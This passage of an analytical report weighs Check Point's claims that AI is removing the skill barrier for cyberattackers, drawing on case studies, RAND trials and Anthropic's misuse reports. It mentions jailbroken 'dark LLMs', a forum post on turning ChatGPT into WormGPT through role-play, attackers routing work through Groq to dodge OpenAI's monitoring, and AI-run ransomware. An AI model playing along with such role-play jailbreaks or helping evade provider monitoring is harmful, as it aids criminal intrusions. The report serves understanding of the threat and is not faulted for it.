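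Check Point Research supported the claim mostly with government deadlines. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ordered federal civilian agencies to fix certain high-risk flaws within three days. CERT-In, its Indian counterpart, advised organizations to contain and patch the most critical ones within 12 hours. These deadlines show that officials are worried, but they don't measure how fast attackers move. The press release called the 12-hour limit "mandated", while the full report describes it as advice.

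The report has better evidence that fast exploits are possible. Claude Mythos Preview produced a working exploit on the first attempt about 83% of the time, but Anthropic had given only a small number of trusted organizations access to it. Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* repeats that attackers often have exploits within hours, but it summarizes Check Point's report, so it adds no independent support.

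The best figure supporting Check Point is Zanger's median of under a day between a flaw's disclosure and its first use. That fits "hours" but not "from days", because the median fell from about a year. It also measures something slightly different, because an attacker may have an exploit ready well before using it.

By mid-November 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 software flaws recorded that year, over twice the total for 2025, Clubic reported that month. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%.

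At a steady rate of 1.4%, defenders would face 1,400 exploited flaws out of 100,000, compared with fewer than 700 out of 2025's smaller total. The number for 2026 may still rise, because attackers have had little time to use the flaws that researchers found most recently.

This is consistent with the claim about speed, since attackers could exploit the same share of flaws as before but get to each one sooner. But it suggests that faster exploit-writing hasn't led attackers to exploit every flaw they could, perhaps because most aren't worth the trouble.

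### Verdict on autonomous attacks

Finkelstein's January statement was accurate but late, and the July statement is true if it means that one person with AI can do a team's work. No public case by the start of December 2026 shows criminals leaving a whole intrusion to AI, from choosing the target to taking the data. The Astra results suggest that technical limits are no longer the main obstacle, at least on unmonitored networks. Criminals may also have good reason to stay involved, since an AI that invents logins or attacks the wrong target could ruin the operation.

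## Has AI removed the need for skilled attackers?

In July 2026, Check Point quoted Finkelstein as saying that the expertise barrier "is disappearing". Check Point Research was more guarded in the report behind that quotation, writing in the chapter on attacks that AI makes a skilled attacker faster but "doesn't replace the judgment a human still needs". The same chapter describes ready-made phishing services that let people "with very little skill" run a complicated scam.

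Both statements can be true, because an attack takes labor, such as writing code and sorting stolen files, and judgment about what to try next and whether the last step worked. AI plainly supplies a lot of labor, but it is much less clear whether it supplies enough judgment for a beginner with none of their own to carry out an attack.

Finkelstein also described the barrier as what "separated capable attackers from the rest". Suppose AI lets a beginner do twice as much and an expert do five times as much. Beginners can cause more harm than before, but they are also further behind the experts. Evidence that experts have become faster therefore doesn't support the claim, and much of Check Point's evidence is of that kind.

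### The rise and fall of dark LLMs

Dark LLMs were supposed to make attacks easier for unskilled criminals. In its 2025 report, Check Point Research described "a new wave" of them, including GhostGPT, FraudGPT and HackerGPT. Some were mainstream models with a jailbreak (a way around the safety rules) already applied, and others were modified open-source models. The researchers suspected that one site, HackerGPT Lite, was a phishing trap for the criminals who wanted to use it.

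A year later, Check Point Research wrote that the market had peaked and declined. Buyers found the tools technically weak, and mostly low-skill criminals used them. Someone then breached WormGPT and exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. Cheap new services still appear, but most serious criminals have gone back to mainstream models.

The 2025 report also states that WormGPT's makers created it by jailbreaking ChatGPT, which is wrong for the original product. SlashNext, the email security company that drew attention to WormGPT in July 2023, described it as based on GPT-J, an open model from 2021. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks found later products with the same name running on xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral. Check Point Research may therefore have been describing an imitation. Its report includes a forum post that teaches readers to "Convert ChatGPT to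 WormGPT" by asking the chatbot to play a character.

A subscription isn't worth much if a paragraph of role-play gets roughly the same result, which probably helps explain the decline. But the decline doesn't show that attackers still needed expertise. The 19,000 customers are evidence that many people wanted a substitute for skill, and they could turn to mainstream models that were better.

### FunkSec, VoidLink and The Gentlemen

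Check Point Research studied three cases closely enough to give some idea of what the people involved could already do.

| Case | What AI did | Skill the people already had |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, late 2024 | Probably helped write the group's encryption tool | Little, at least for the developer of that tool |
| VoidLink, late 2025 | Wrote about 88,000 lines of attack software in under a week | Deep security knowledge and disciplined engineering |
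| The Gentlemen, 2026 | Helped build an internal management tool in three days | Enough to run an established ransomware business |

FunkSec fits Finkelstein's claim best. Check Point Research ranked it the leading ransomware group of December 2024 and judged that AI had let "a relatively inexperienced developer" produce work above their level. The group's members distinguished "coders", who could write software themselves, from "developers", who depended on AI.

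The leader's statement that AI powered at least 20% of operations is much weaker evidence. Nobody defined what the 20% was a share of, and the group advertised its AI tools, so it had a reason to exaggerate. Criminals do inflate such claims. For example, Check Point Research found that an "AI-powered" feature in a password-stealing program called Rhadamanthys used an older kind of text recognition.

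VoidLink is more impressive as software but supports a different conclusion. It is a toolkit for controlling Linux computers after a break-in, and Check Point Research first thought a team had spent months building it. The developer's security mistakes then exposed the planning files. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) explains how one person built it. The developer set goals and limits, had an AI agent draw up a plan for three imaginary teams, and reviewed the code as the agent wrote and tested it in stages. The researchers estimated that the same job would take three human teams 30 weeks.

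The digest credits the result to this method combined with "deep security knowledge", so the work still required an expert. Finkelstein's signed introduction nevertheless uses VoidLink to illustrate the change and calls the products of AI-assisted operations "the clearest evidence" of how far the barrier has fallen. VoidLink is very good evidence that one expert can now do the work of many, but it doesn't show what a beginner would have produced. The digest suggests a beginner would have done worse, since most forum users asked a model for malware as if typing into a search engine and got unsophisticated results.

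The Gentlemen look more like ordinary criminals. The group rents its ransomware to partners and had published the names of more than 330 victims by May 2026. Its administrator built the management tool with AI but warned the others, "you still need to understand what you are doing." The warning is unusually credible because it comes from the group's own communications and from someone who had just benefited from AI. Members also discussed running their own model on stolen data but admitted they didn't know how.

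### Experiments with novices

Controlled experiments are a better test than case studies, which can't show what the same person would have managed without AI. The most relevant experiment is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, a randomized trial that the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organization RAND. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers measured what difference access to AI made for people below expert level.

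AI made little difference in the earlier trial. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants generally struggled even with AI, and that the benefit was not statistically significant. The researchers couldn't distinguish it from chance, so a modest benefit remains possible. On the harder challenges, people with AI almost never succeeded.

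The same RAND team reached a very different conclusion in June 2026, after comparing AI agents with humans. It found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive capabilities "much more broadly available" than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. This is probably because a beginner must understand, carry out and correct a chatbot's advice, while an agent can do those things itself.

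This second study came out less than three weeks before Finkelstein's statement and is the best independent support for it. But the study scored agents on challenges, and a novice using an agent to commit a real crime would still have to pick a target, notice invented results and avoid arrest. A new randomized trial with beginners directing current agents would much better measure what novices can do.

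Competition results suggest otherwise. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers a three-day hacking contest with 36 challenges, in which the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams. Experienced teams gained a lot from AI, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. The contest was not a controlled trial, so the AI teams may have differed from the others in ways unrelated to AI. If the pattern is real, AI was widening the gap between skilled and unskilled hackers, which Finkelstein had said was disappearing.

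In *Why metaphor may dictate your security strategy*, Cisco Talos researchers describe much the same split among real attackers, with novices assembling "buggy malware" while sophisticated groups build automated platforms.

### Skill among the attackers Anthropic caught

Anthropic has the largest published set of cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzed 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential harm. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

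Technical skill only weakly predicted the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues removed skill from the total and found a correlation of 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring 0.28 shows that differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the remaining score. The researchers also saw more low- and mid-skill attackers using Claude during live operations, whereas earlier these attackers had mostly used it to prepare.

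That partly supports Finkelstein. The score measures how worrying the misuse is, not whether an attack will succeed, so a clumsy attacker with alarming requests can score high and still fail. Better detection may account for some of the rise. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used Claude to move between computers inside a victim's network, which is one sign of a serious intrusion.

By September, Anthropic's language was as strong as Finkelstein's. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has a section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", which argues that a hacktivist with stolen access keys, loosely connected criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier.

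Some of these people had technical skill. One French-speaking criminal, a suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, ran ten cloud servers that downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords left in the code. The same person carelessly left a server address and several account keys exposed. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) describes two undergraduates at a Chinese university whose automated system produced more than a dozen possible, previously unknown software flaws in a month. The students were junior, but it took skill to keep a group of AI agents searching for flaws around the clock.

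The hacktivist, who acted alone in targeting European political parties, is a better candidate for someone whose lack of skill AI made up for. But Anthropic chose its cases for being notable and novel, and warned that they "aren't typical misuse". They show what some small actors can do with AI, not how many beginners tried and failed.

In September 2026, Check Point Research reported what it called the first "agentic ransomware", JADEPUFFER. According to Check Point's Japanese press release, *チェック・ポイント・リサーチ、AI脅威動向レポートを発表 サイバー脅威はAIをめぐり新たな段階へ* (2026), a person started the attack and an AI model then carried out the whole extortion operation. This comes closer to a criminal attack run entirely by AI than GTG-1002 or the Mexican government breach did. Starting such an attack may take almost no skill, but someone first has to build the system that runs it. If criminals begin renting out such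 systems, as they already do with phishing services, the renters could need very little expertise.

### Can criminals run their own models?

The barrier also depends on whether AI companies can keep criminals from using good models. A criminal can download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are public, and run it on private hardware without risking an account or leaving a record with a provider. In July 2026, Check Point Research reported that most attackers still preferred jailbroken mainstream models. Those who had tried self-hosting complained of errors, poor performance and expensive hardware.

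The forum discussions in the January–February digest explain why. Users estimated costs of $5,000 to $50,000 and three to 12 months of training. One seller of hacking tools concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive". But two of the models that Check Point Research found users installing, versions of WizardLM and OpenHermes, date from 2023, so their failures are weak evidence about what a criminal could do with a good open model in late 2026.

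Criminals can also use open-weight models without hosting them. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) reports that EvilTokens ran its Llama models through Groq, a commercial hosting company, and so kept the riskiest writing away from OpenAI's more closely monitored service. More advanced attackers generally mixed commercial and open models, according to the digest.

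Check Point Research's September findings suggest that criminals still mainly wanted commercial AI. In one campaign, attackers collected nearly 3,000 keys and logins for AI accounts in seven weeks. The July finding was probably right about the models criminals had tried, but it may not hold for newer, stronger ones. Cost and setup are still obstacles, though criminals who overcome them would be the hardest to spot.

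### Fraud and intrusion compared

Finkelstein's claim is largely right for low-skill fraud. A buyer of a service like EvilTokens doesn't have to choose a model, get around its safety rules or write a convincing email, because the seller has done all of that. The buyer mostly needs money and a willingness to commit the crime. But criminals sold phishing kits long before language models, so the need for skill was already falling before AI reduced it further.

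As of July 2026, "is disappearing" was too strong for complex intrusions, while "compressing steadily", the milder wording in Finkelstein's signed introduction, was about right. One capable person can now do a team's work, and people of moderate skill can attempt more than they could a year earlier. But the only randomized trial found no clear benefit for novices, and most well-documented successes involved someone who was already skilled. That trial ended in January, before the agents that changed RAND's assessment, so the stronger wording could become accurate fairly soon.
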